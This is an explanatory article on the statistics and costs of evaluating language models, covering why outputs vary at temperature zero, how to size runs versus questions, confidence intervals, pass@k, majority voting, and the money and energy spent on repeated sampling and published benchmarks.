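
Answers vary even at a temperature of zero, ultimately because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

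*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that a language model's answers can vary with the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. The software divides up the work differently for different batch sizes to keep the GPU busy, which changes the order in which numbers are added and therefore how the results are rounded. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The paper rejects the common explanation that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results down to the last bit.

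In one experiment, the lab asked a large open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City".

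The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, it increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) also found a substantial slowdown and suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is largely confined to debugging and verification.

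Prompt caching can also change the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests that sent requests one at a time so that the batch could not vary. Reusing a stored prompt still changes how many tokens the model processes at once. This matters for repeated sampling because the first run typically processes the whole prompt and later runs read most of it from the cache. The paper also cites an experiment in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

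Agents add more sources of variation. A web page may change between runs, or a database may return a new record, and fixing the random seed can't prevent either. Hydari and Iqbal also describe how a small difference in wording can grow once the software turns the model's text into an action. One run of a customer-support agent might check the customer's account while another passes the case to a human, after which the two runs have different histories.

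### Updates that nobody announces

Providers can also change the model or the software around it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that they update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that a customer's program calls.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities. The probabilities vary a little between requests, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the usual range. Monitoring one model this way costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

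A study of 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI. Nebius said it makes changes regularly but would not give details, and no provider confirmed a specific change. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a month-long study of one endpoint would have roughly a 7% chance of encountering a change. The rate varied widely between providers, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

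More runs average out random draws and rounding, but they don't correct for a model update. If the model changes halfway through ten runs, the average describes a mixture of two models. Sending all the runs within a day or two reduces this risk. Researchers comparing two prompts can also alternate between them, so that an update affects both about equally. An update after the study can still make its results out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that unannounced changes weaken the link between published evaluations and the systems that people use.

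A model's score can change from run to run even when its settings are meant to make it deterministic. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) used such settings to run five models ten times each on eight common tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. The gap between picking the best and the worst of the ten answers to each question was as large as 70%. None of the models gave repeatable accuracy on every task. These figures are the most extreme results, from models that are now more than two years old, so they show that the problem can be serious but not how large it usually is.

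### The variance of a score

A study might grade each answer as right (1) or wrong (0) and report the average as the model's score. That score would change if the model answered the questions again or if the researcher picked other questions of the same kind.

If a model answers question *i* correctly with probability *p*ᵢ, its score on a single run has a variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). This is zero if the model always or never gets the question right, and reaches a maximum of 0.25 if it is right half the time. The average score over *R* independent runs has a variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *R*.

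Questions also differ in difficulty, so *p*ᵢ varies from one to the next. Call the variance of *p*ᵢ between questions *B*, and the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) within questions *W*. For a question picked at random, the average of *R* runs has a variance of *B* + *W* / *R*. The score is the mean of *N* such averages, so

Variance of the score = (*B* + *W* / *R*) / *N*

Adding questions shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the term with *W*. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

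For right-or-wrong answers, *B* and *W* always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's average score. With an average of 60%, they add up to 0.24, but either one can make up any share of that total. At one extreme, the model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. *W* is then zero, and a second run produces the same scores as the first. At the other extreme, the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. *B* is then zero, and ten runs of 100 questions are as informative as one run of 1,000. A single run gives the same standard error in both cases and cannot show which one applies.

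### The ceiling on what repetition buys

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the split for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 graded runs. LeetCode's test suite determined whether each program passed.

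GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs with the detailed prompt. For that model *B* was 0.188 and *W* was 0.055, and putting those values into the formula gives these intervals:

| GPT-4.1 | 95% interval around the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 99 questions, one run | ±9.7 |
| 99 questions, five runs | ±8.8 |
| 99 questions, unlimited runs | ±8.5 |
| 198 questions, one run | ±6.9 |

Doubling the number of questions helps more than running the original ones forever. The most that repetition can do is remove *W*, which cuts the variance by a factor of 1 + *W* / *B*. Zhou and colleagues call this factor the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34, which means that unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14%. The highest value was 1.71, for Gemini 3 Flash, a narrowing of 23%. (These summaries leave out two models whose settings were inconsistent.)

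Repetition helped so little because most problems were either easy or too hard for a given model. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. Repetition could help more on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

Higher temperatures make the draws more random and tend to raise *W*. Most of the models ran at 0.3, lower than the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies that take many attempts per problem. Since many of the newest models don't allow a temperature as low as 0.3, the 14% and 23% figures could be too low for them. Switching between the two prompts, however, shifted the ceiling by a median of only 0.05.

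### Intervals that treat runs as questions

Five runs of 99 problems produce 495 results, but repeated runs of the same problem are not independent. A formula that treats all 495 results as independent therefore gives a confidence interval that is too narrow.

For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide from end to end. An interval for the model's score on new problems of the same kind should have been 18.2 points wide. For its score on these 99 problems alone, 4.1 points would have been enough, because differences in difficulty add no uncertainty when the set of problems is fixed. The pooled interval was typically about half the proper width for new problems and about twice the proper width for the fixed set.

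With the correct intervals for new problems, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of the 16 models. They could not determine the order of the top three. A ranking that gave only one score per model, or used pooled intervals, would have looked much more decisive than the data justified.

A clustered interval avoids the mistake by treating all the runs of a question as one unit. The job site Indeed gives a recipe on its engineering blog:

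1. Draw *N* questions at random from the study, allowing the same question to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the runs of each question drawn, and compute the score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores. The rest span the 95% interval.

This is a form of bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. In Indeed's simulation with 200 questions and five runs, the interval contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time, almost exactly as intended. Zhou and colleagues also resampled the runs within each question. In the simulation, this made the intervals about 30% too wide because it counts the randomness of the runs twice. It did little harm in the programming study, where *W* was small, but skipping the extra step is safer when *W* isn't known in advance.

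### The best number of runs for a budget

Someone has to write good questions and check the answers, and questions that have already circulated online may be in the model's training data. If new questions were free, the best plan would be to run every question once and spend the whole budget on more questions.

Let a new question cost *c*_q and a run cost *c*_r. A study then costs *N* × (*c*_q + *R* × *c*_r). For a fixed budget, this determines *N* once *R* is chosen, and the variance of the score is proportional to

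(*B* + *W* / *R*) × (*c*_q + *R* × *c*_r)

Two of the terms in this product depend on *R*: *B* × *c*_r × *R*, which grows with more runs, and *W* × *c*_q / *R*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving for *R* gives the formula in Zhou and colleagues' paper:

*R*\* = √((*W* / *B*) × (*c*_q / *c*_r))

They estimate *W* / *B* at 0.28 for their benchmark. Suppose a new question costs $5 to write and check. A reasoning run on Fable 5.2 costs about 20 cents per question, so a new question costs as much as 24.5 runs. The best number of runs per question is then √(0.28 × 24.5), or about 2.6, which in practice means two or three.

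The cheaper a run is relative to a question, the more runs per question are worth buying. At the same ratio of 0.28, five runs per question are best when a question costs 88 times as much as a run. Repeating runs to gain precision is worthwhile only when a question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run.

A researcher can miss the best number of runs without losing much precision. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if questions cost ten times as much as the researcher assumed, so that about 16 runs would have been best, using five makes the interval only 1.3% wider than it could have been. If questions cost a tenth as much as assumed, using five makes it 9% wider. Doing too many runs is the worse error in this case.

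### Comparing two models

Most studies want to know whether one model, or one prompt, is better than another, and repetition is worth more there. Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. If a researcher subtracts one model's result from the other's question by question, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The randomness of the runs does not cancel, because the models draw their tokens independently. The variance of the difference is

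(*B*_diff + (*W*₁ + *W*₂) / *R*) / *N*

where *B*_diff is the variance between questions in the gap between the two models' probabilities of success, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the within-question variances of the models.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests. The part due to runs was usually larger than the part due to questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, and the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from the runs.

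Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For models that score around 50%, a researcher who runs each problem once and ignores the pairing needs a difference of about 11 points for statistical significance. Comparing the models question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Most of the apparent disagreement between Wang's result and that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that repetition has almost no benefit, seems to arise because they concern different quantities. The limit Zhou and colleagues found applies to a single model's score, where most of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty. Wang's result applies to the difference between models' scores, where much of that variation cancels out.

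Temperature probably explains part of the rest. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise came from differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from differences between runs at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues also compared models on the same problems, with five runs each, and still couldn't distinguish most models from those ranked next to them, which isn't surprising with only 99 problems and such similar scores.

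The benefit of repeated runs also depends on what is being compared. One study tested whether several small models did better on mathematics and biology questions when they reasoned step by step. The share of the variance that repetition can't remove ranged from almost none to about 90% across these comparisons, so a researcher can't safely reuse the figure from someone else's test.

### When a study needs many runs

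Sometimes the questions tested are the only ones of interest. A regulator may care about a particular set of 50 scenarios, or a company may want to know how a model handles its own list of forms. The variance is then *W* / (*N* × *R*), which falls with every added run. The swings that Atil and colleagues found are of this kind, since every run used the same questions.

Even so, detecting a small difference can take many runs. GPT-4.1 scored 0.6 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini on the 99 programming problems. Based on the variances in Zhou and colleagues' data, it would take about 100 runs per model to show that the difference was real on those same problems. Estimating *W* requires at least two runs, so a study with only one can't give an interval for a fixed set.

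#### Success every time

An average score is a poor measure of a model's reliability. A customer-service agent that handles requests correctly on 60% of runs might always succeed on some requests and always fail on others, or it might be unpredictable on all of them. A stricter measure is the share of tasks that the model completes on all *k* runs.

On tau-bench, a 2024 test in which agents deal with simulated customers, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 60% of the retail tasks in a single run, but only about 25% of them in all eight of eight runs. If every task had had the same 60% chance of success in each run, the agent would have completed less than 2% of them all eight times (0.6⁸). It must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and only sometimes or almost never on others.

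The programming study shows the same pattern:

| Model, detailed prompt | Runs passed | Problems passed on all five runs | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 75.8% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 36.4% | 5% |

Multiplying averages gives a badly wrong answer here, so the researcher needs at least *k* runs of each task. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* all succeed is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task with eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, this is 56 / 252, or 22%. The measure is the average of this chance over all the tasks, and runs beyond *k* make it more precise.

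#### The spread of answers

Some questions have no correct answer, and the study is about how often the model gives each possible one. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, looked at which websites AI search engines cite when people ask about products and services. They put 32 German-language prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, up to ten times each, and compared answers that came within 24 hours of one another. (One of the authors is affiliated with a company, Aurora Intelligence.)

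The score for each pair of answers is the number of sources cited in both divided by the number cited in either, so identical lists would score 1. The averages for the four product areas were between 0.32 and 0.43. Answers from consecutive days overlapped by about the same amount, 0.34 to 0.42, so most of the day-to-day change was probably random and not a response to news or new web pages. The sources cited in a single answer were therefore a poor guide to what the next user would see.

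The usual margin-of-error formula for a proportion gives the number of runs needed for a single prompt. If a model recommends a product half the time, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±31 percentage points with ten runs, ±10 with 100 and ±3 with 1,000. Ten runs are enough to show that the answer varies, but too few to measure how often the model recommends the product.

Researchers also repeat runs to get a steadier rating of each item. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2,645 photographs of lecture boards 50 times each, or 132,250 scores on each scale if every run succeeded. Averaging 50 independent runs reduces the random error in a photograph's score to about a seventh of that in a single run.

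That precision is useful for comparing the model with human raters on individual photographs, as the researchers did for 100. It probably mattered less for their main result, a correlation between readability and student ratings across 56 courses. Courses averaged 47 photographs each, and the correlation barely changed when the researchers kept only one or two photographs per lecture. Fewer runs would likely have given nearly the same answer for far less money.

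#### Rare behaviour

A researcher who sees no harmful answer in 100 runs can't conclude that the model never gives one. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 100 runs without a single case, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a study needs about 30,000 such runs, which would cost $6,120 with reasoning answers on Fable 5.2.

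At the point where the answers in the Feynman test first diverged, the model wrote "New York City" in eight of 1,000 runs. At that rate, a researcher who stopped after ten runs would have had a 92% chance of not seeing it, and one who stopped after 100 would still have had a 45% chance.

Repeating the same prompts can also make the bound look stronger than it is. If 1,000 prompts are each run ten times and the behaviour never appears in the 10,000 queries, the average rate on those particular prompts is probably below 0.03%. But if the behaviour appears every time for a few unusual prompts and never for the others, ten runs reveal no more than one, and the study has tested only 1,000 cases. The safe bound for new prompts is therefore 0.3%. Using 10,000 different prompts instead would lower it to 0.03%, provided the behaviour still never appeared.

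### Ten runs of 1,000 questions, or more questions?

If the model scores 60% in the example study and *W* / *B* is 0.28, as in the programming test, *B* is about 0.19 and *W* about 0.05. The table gives the resulting 95% margins for reasoning answers on Fable 5.2, at full price and without caching.

| Design | Cost of the queries | Margin for questions of this kind | Margin for these exact questions |
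|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one run | $204 | ±3.0 points | ±1.4 points |
| 1,000 questions, three runs | $612 | ±2.8 points | ±0.8 points |
| 1,000 questions, ten runs | $2,040 | ±2.7 points | ±0.4 points |
| 10,000 questions, one run | $2,040 | ±1.0 point | ±0.4 points |

A researcher who wants to know how well the model answers questions of this kind gains very little from running each question ten times. The nine extra runs narrow the margin of error as much as adding 245 new questions and running each of them once. The second and third runs are equivalent to about 171 of those questions, and the other seven to only 74.

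The researcher needs only 245 new questions to match ten runs, not 9,000, which would cost $45,000 at $5 each. Spending the $1,836 on those 245 leaves about $7.30 to write and check each one, after paying for its single run. If good questions cost less than that, they are a better purchase than extra runs. With short answers, nine extra runs cost only $144, and the break-even price of a question falls to 57 cents. It is hard to write a useful question at that price, so repeating the existing ones makes sense.

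Repeated runs are easier to justify if the study compares two models on the same 1,000 questions. Wang's rule of thumb is that with one run each, the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of a single score, so the models would have to differ by about 3 points for the result to be significant. On MATH500, Wang typically found that the runs contributed at least twice as much standard error as the questions. If they contribute twice as much here, ten runs of each model would reduce the difference needed to about 1.6 points. Whether that is worth an extra $1,836 per model depends on whether a difference of 2 points would matter.

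The ratio of 0.28 may be wrong for other questions. To test it, running 100 of the questions three times would cost about $61 and give rough estimates of both *B* and *W*. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the variance ceiling from two or three runs on half of their problems and checked it against the other half, their estimate was off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, a large error when the median ceiling is only 1.34. A 100-question trial can still show whether the model gives nearly the same result every time or gives varying results on half the questions.

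## Paying for many attempts to get one better answer

Repeated runs can produce a better answer as well as a more precise score. If a model solves a problem on only some attempts, a researcher can pay for several and keep a correct one, though the hard part is identifying it.

### Majority voting, best-of-n and pass@k

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program collects *n* answers and returns the most common one. It must recognise when two answers are equal even if they are written differently, though it doesn't have to judge them. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3. Comparing such expressions can take as long as generating them.

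Best-of-*n* selection uses a checker to score all *n* answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The checker might be a set of software tests, a program that verifies proofs, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to rate answers.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A perfect checker would achieve this score, so it sets an upper limit for both methods. The average pass@k over a set of problems is called coverage.

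If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The researcher doesn't know *p*, however, and using the observed success rate in its place gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimate starts from *n* samples, of which *c* are correct, with *n* at least as large as *k*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C again counts combinations, so the fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* are all wrong. If three of ten samples are correct and *k* is 5, the fraction is 21 / 252, so pass@5 is 91.7%. Putting 30% into the simpler formula would give 83.2%. Reliability, measured as the chance that all five picked samples are correct, is zero.

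### Many cheap attempts against one expensive one

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, kept rising. On programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

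The paper also compares prices, giving the totals below for five DeepSeek attempts and for the two closed models. The other two totals are based on the same DeepSeek price of 0.72 cents per attempt.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
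| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

With five attempts at each issue, DeepSeek solved more issues than Claude did with one, for less than a third of the cost. Another 245 attempts at each issue solved only 79 more issues, at $6.69 per additional issue solved. At 250 attempts, DeepSeek cost five times as much per solved issue as Claude did with one attempt.

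The price gap between models is wider now. If the answers are equally long, 80 attempts on Claude Haiku 5.5 cost as much as one on Fable 5.2. The better purchase depends on the task. Brown and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on mathematics problems and formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on programming contests.

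Even software tests are imperfect checkers. The tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues gave inconsistent results on the same code, and the tests for 35 of 122 programming contest problems rejected a solution known to be correct.

### Why returns diminish

Brown and colleagues fitted their coverage curves with the equation log(coverage) ≈ *a* × *k*ᵇ, where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the task. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this fit is puzzling. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. That chance shrinks exponentially, so coverage should approach 100% much faster than the fitted curve does.

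This happens because problems differ in difficulty. A few have a tiny chance of being solved on any one attempt, and they make up most of the problems still unsolved after many attempts. If every problem had a 50% chance per attempt, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average would still be 50%, but the unsolved share after *k* attempts would be 1 / (*k* + 1), or 9% after ten and 1% after 100.

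A one-attempt score therefore isn't enough to predict how many problems a model will solve in 100 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate how the success rates are distributed across problems and calculate the curve from that. In tests on synthetic data, this was as accurate as fitting the curve directly and needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

### The cost of a solved problem at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

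Suppose that in the example study the model always solves 500 of the 1,000 questions, solves 200 half the time, solves 100 once in 50 attempts, and never solves the other 200. Its average score is about 60%. If it attempted every question five times, about 80% of the questions would have the same result each time, which matches what Zhou and colleagues found on their programming problems.

The table covers reasoning answers on Fable 5.2 without caching and assumes a perfect, free checker. Fable's energy use is unknown, so the energy column uses 3.91 Wh per answer, the median that Oviedo and colleagues estimate for an answer of this length from a large open-weight model.

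| Attempts per question | Total cost | Questions solved | Cost per solved question | Energy per solved question | Cost per solved question, stopping at the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $204 | 602 | $0.34 | 6.5 Wh | $0.34 |
| 10 | $2,040 | 718 | $2.84 | 54 Wh | $1.08 |
| 100 | $20,400 | 787 | $25.93 | 497 Wh | $6.54 |

Going from one attempt to ten solves 116 more questions at about $16 each. Going from ten to 100 solves another 69 at about $267 each, and a human expert might well answer them for less.

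Stopping at the first success saves a lot because the easy questions need only one attempt. With a limit of 100 attempts, nearly 80% of the remaining spending goes on the 200 questions that the model never solves. A lower limit would avoid most of that waste but miss some of the questions that the model solves once in 50 attempts.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, have a simple measure for this kind of retrying:

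Cost of a correct answer = cost per attempt / chance of success

At 20.4 cents an attempt, the average cost of a correct answer is 41 cents for a question the model solves half the time, $10.20 for one it solves once in 50 attempts, and infinite for one it never solves.

### Without a checker

With 100 samples per problem, Brown and colleagues' smaller Llama model gave at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset. With 10,000 samples, it did so for 98.4%. The researchers tried to pick out the correct answers with majority voting, a reward model and a combination of the two. Over the same range of samples, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

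Voting stops improving because it finds the model's most common answer, which more samples don't change. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting's chance of returning the right one falls to zero as the number of samples grows. With only two possible answers and a 60% chance of success per attempt, five votes give the right answer 68% of the time and 101 votes 98% of the time. With a 40% chance per attempt, five votes give the right answer 32% of the time and 101 votes 2% of the time.

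Voting can pick the right answer even when the model is right less than 50% of the time. For example, a model that is right only 30% of the time still wins the vote if no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. Voting should therefore work better on questions with open numerical answers than on multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers are split among only a few options.

In the example study, voting could solve at most about 700 questions, however many samples the researcher bought. It would fail on the 100 questions that the model solves once in 50 attempts, because the correct answer would almost never be the most common one.

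Voting also takes many samples when the model is only slightly better than chance. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that raising accuracy from 55% to 99.9% by voting takes about 1,400 samples, while a good checker would need a few dozen calls. That figure comes from a cautious bound, and a normal approximation gives about 950. Even 950 reasoning answers to one question would cost $194 on Fable 5.2.

In practice the gains often end much sooner. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) combined votes from three prompts to extract facts about crop breeding. The score rose from 0.481 with one sample per prompt to 0.520 with 15. Quadrupling the samples to 60 per prompt raised it by another 0.001.

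More votes can make an agent worse. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) had agents vote on each action they took on websites. On one test, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate action per step to 15.1% with 20, probably because the model worded the same action in several ways, which split its votes.

Erol and colleagues tested voting with three and four samples on six datasets, and it did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of them. Three samples cost three times as much as one, so accuracy would have to triple to compensate. Their measure assumes the user can spot a wrong answer and try again. If a wrong answer goes unnoticed and does damage, voting can be worth the money even though each correct answer costs more.

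### Shared prompts and spare capacity

When a program asks for *n* answers to the same prompt, the model can process the prompt once and generate all the answers from it:

Cost of *n* samples = prompt tokens × input price + *n* × output tokens × output price

If the provider charges for the prompt only once, 100 short answers to one question on Fable 5.2 cost $1.20, compared with $1.60 for 100 separate queries. For 100 reasoning answers, the cost falls only from $20.40 to $20.00, because a single prompt charge, like caching, doesn't reduce the cost of output.

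The energy saving is even smaller for ordinary prompts because they take little energy to process. Ruf and Detyniecki's 112,000-token prompt used about as much energy as 150 output tokens, so processing it once for ten answers of 300 tokens each, instead of ten times, would save 30% of the total energy.

Laboratory tests have found much larger savings, but mostly for a different reason. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) gave two small models grade-school mathematics problems and took a majority vote over eight answers. Generating the eight together used only 1.6 to 2.0 times as much energy as generating one, because a chip working on a single answer leaves much of its capacity unused. Generating them one after another used 4.6 to 4.9 times as much energy as generating them together.

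Researchers who run a model on their own hardware should therefore generate the samples together. A busy provider, however, has already filled its chips with other customers' requests. Eight more answers take up space that those requests could have used, so generating all eight probably takes closer to eight times the energy of generating one.

### Energy per correct answer

Voting raised the accuracy of both of Kashaniyan and Jannesari's models. Dividing the energy per question by the accuracy gives the energy per correct answer:

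| Model | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, eight samples | Energy per correct answer, one sample | Energy per correct answer, eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 81.4% | 89.8% | 0.22 Wh | 0.40 Wh |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.4% | 69.8% | 0.32 Wh | 0.39 Wh |

Even with the spare capacity, voting used more energy per correct answer. The weaker model did better because it had more room to improve.

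Switching to a different model is often a better use of energy than sampling more answers. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) tested voting with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on several school and university subjects. Accuracy rose by 0 to 19%, and energy use by 72 to 177%. Switching to an 8-billion-parameter model gave a better trade-off between accuracy and energy.

Yang and Armour compared open-weight models that scored above 80% on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. A correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh, depending on the model and hardware. That 33-fold gap is larger than the difference between one sample and eight in any of these experiments, so a researcher should compare models before paying for more samples.

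### Several attempts or one longer chain of reasoning

The same tokens could instead go into one longer answer. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (Jin, Wei and Brooks, 2025) compared five-sample voting with versions of the same models trained to reason at length. On mathematics, voting used 2.6 times as much energy as a single ordinary answer and reasoning used 3.7 times as much, but reasoning gave far more accuracy per unit of energy. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 83.2% on MATH500, while a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning scored 45.7% and used three times the energy. On common-sense questions, however, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered the score.

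*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks that require many steps without a mistake. Given the same number of tokens, voting over short answers improved accuracy slightly but could not match step-by-step reasoning, because voting can't supply an intermediate step that every short answer skips.

The result changes when the model already reasons at length. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared ways of using a fixed number of thinking tokens on mathematics problems. Telling the model to wait and think more sometimes lowered its accuracy. Splitting the tokens among several separate chains of reasoning raised accuracy by 10.1% over the model's normal reasoning.

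In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared independent attempts with a sequence in which the model saw its earlier solutions and tried again, to find out why their performance differs. With the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better on both mathematics and programming.

Voting over the sequence's answers did not close the gap. The longer prompt was not the cause either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming problems at about 63%. The main cause seems to be that the model kept reusing its first idea. Later solutions closely resembled earlier ones, and the model used fewer thinking tokens on them, in some cases under 2,000 on average. The sequences therefore used fewer tokens than the independent attempts, so this is a weaker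 comparison at equal spending than the fixed-budget experiment.

These results favour letting the model finish one full chain of reasoning, then spending any further tokens on new attempts. The price is almost the same either way. On Fable 5.2, ten answers of 5,000 tokens and one of 50,000 both cost $2 in output. The single long answer probably uses more electricity, because long answers fill the chip's memory, leaving room for fewer other requests. When Yang and Armour let models write up to 128,000 tokens, each token near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as one near the beginning.

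## What whole studies and benchmarks have cost

The example study costs between 20 cents and $2,040, depending on the version. Published evaluations have cost from less than a dollar to more than $100,000.

### Budgets from 2022 to 2026

The cost of an evaluation means little unless you know what was run, because an evaluation can mean one model answering a set of questions once or nine models attempting nine benchmarks. Hugging Face gives costs for HELM, a broad collection of language tests from Stanford University; PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch; and MLE-bench, a data science test. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs new models through a standard set of benchmarks called the Intelligence Index. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 article, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* give the costs of those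 runs.

The other rows are from researchers who published their own spending. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on coding, science, customer service and web tasks. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tested them on the finances of construction companies, and *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) used models to control robots.

| Date | Evaluation | What the money paid for | Cost |
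|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | HELM | One model, up to 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 |
| 2024 | MLE-bench | One agent, 75 contests, one attempt each | about $5,500 |
| 2025 | Artificial Analysis, GPT-4o | One model, seven benchmarks | $109 |
| 2025 | Artificial Analysis, o1 | One model, seven benchmarks | $2,767 |
| 2025 | PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers, with grading | about $9,500 |
| 2025 | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks, one run each | about $40,000 |
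| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 | One model, ten benchmarks | $9,940 |
| June 2026 | CFAgentBench | One open-weight model, 40 tasks, five runs each | $0.78 to $2.98 |
| November 2026 | Toward Agentic Robotics | A whole study, with over 470,000 robot trials | over $120,000 |

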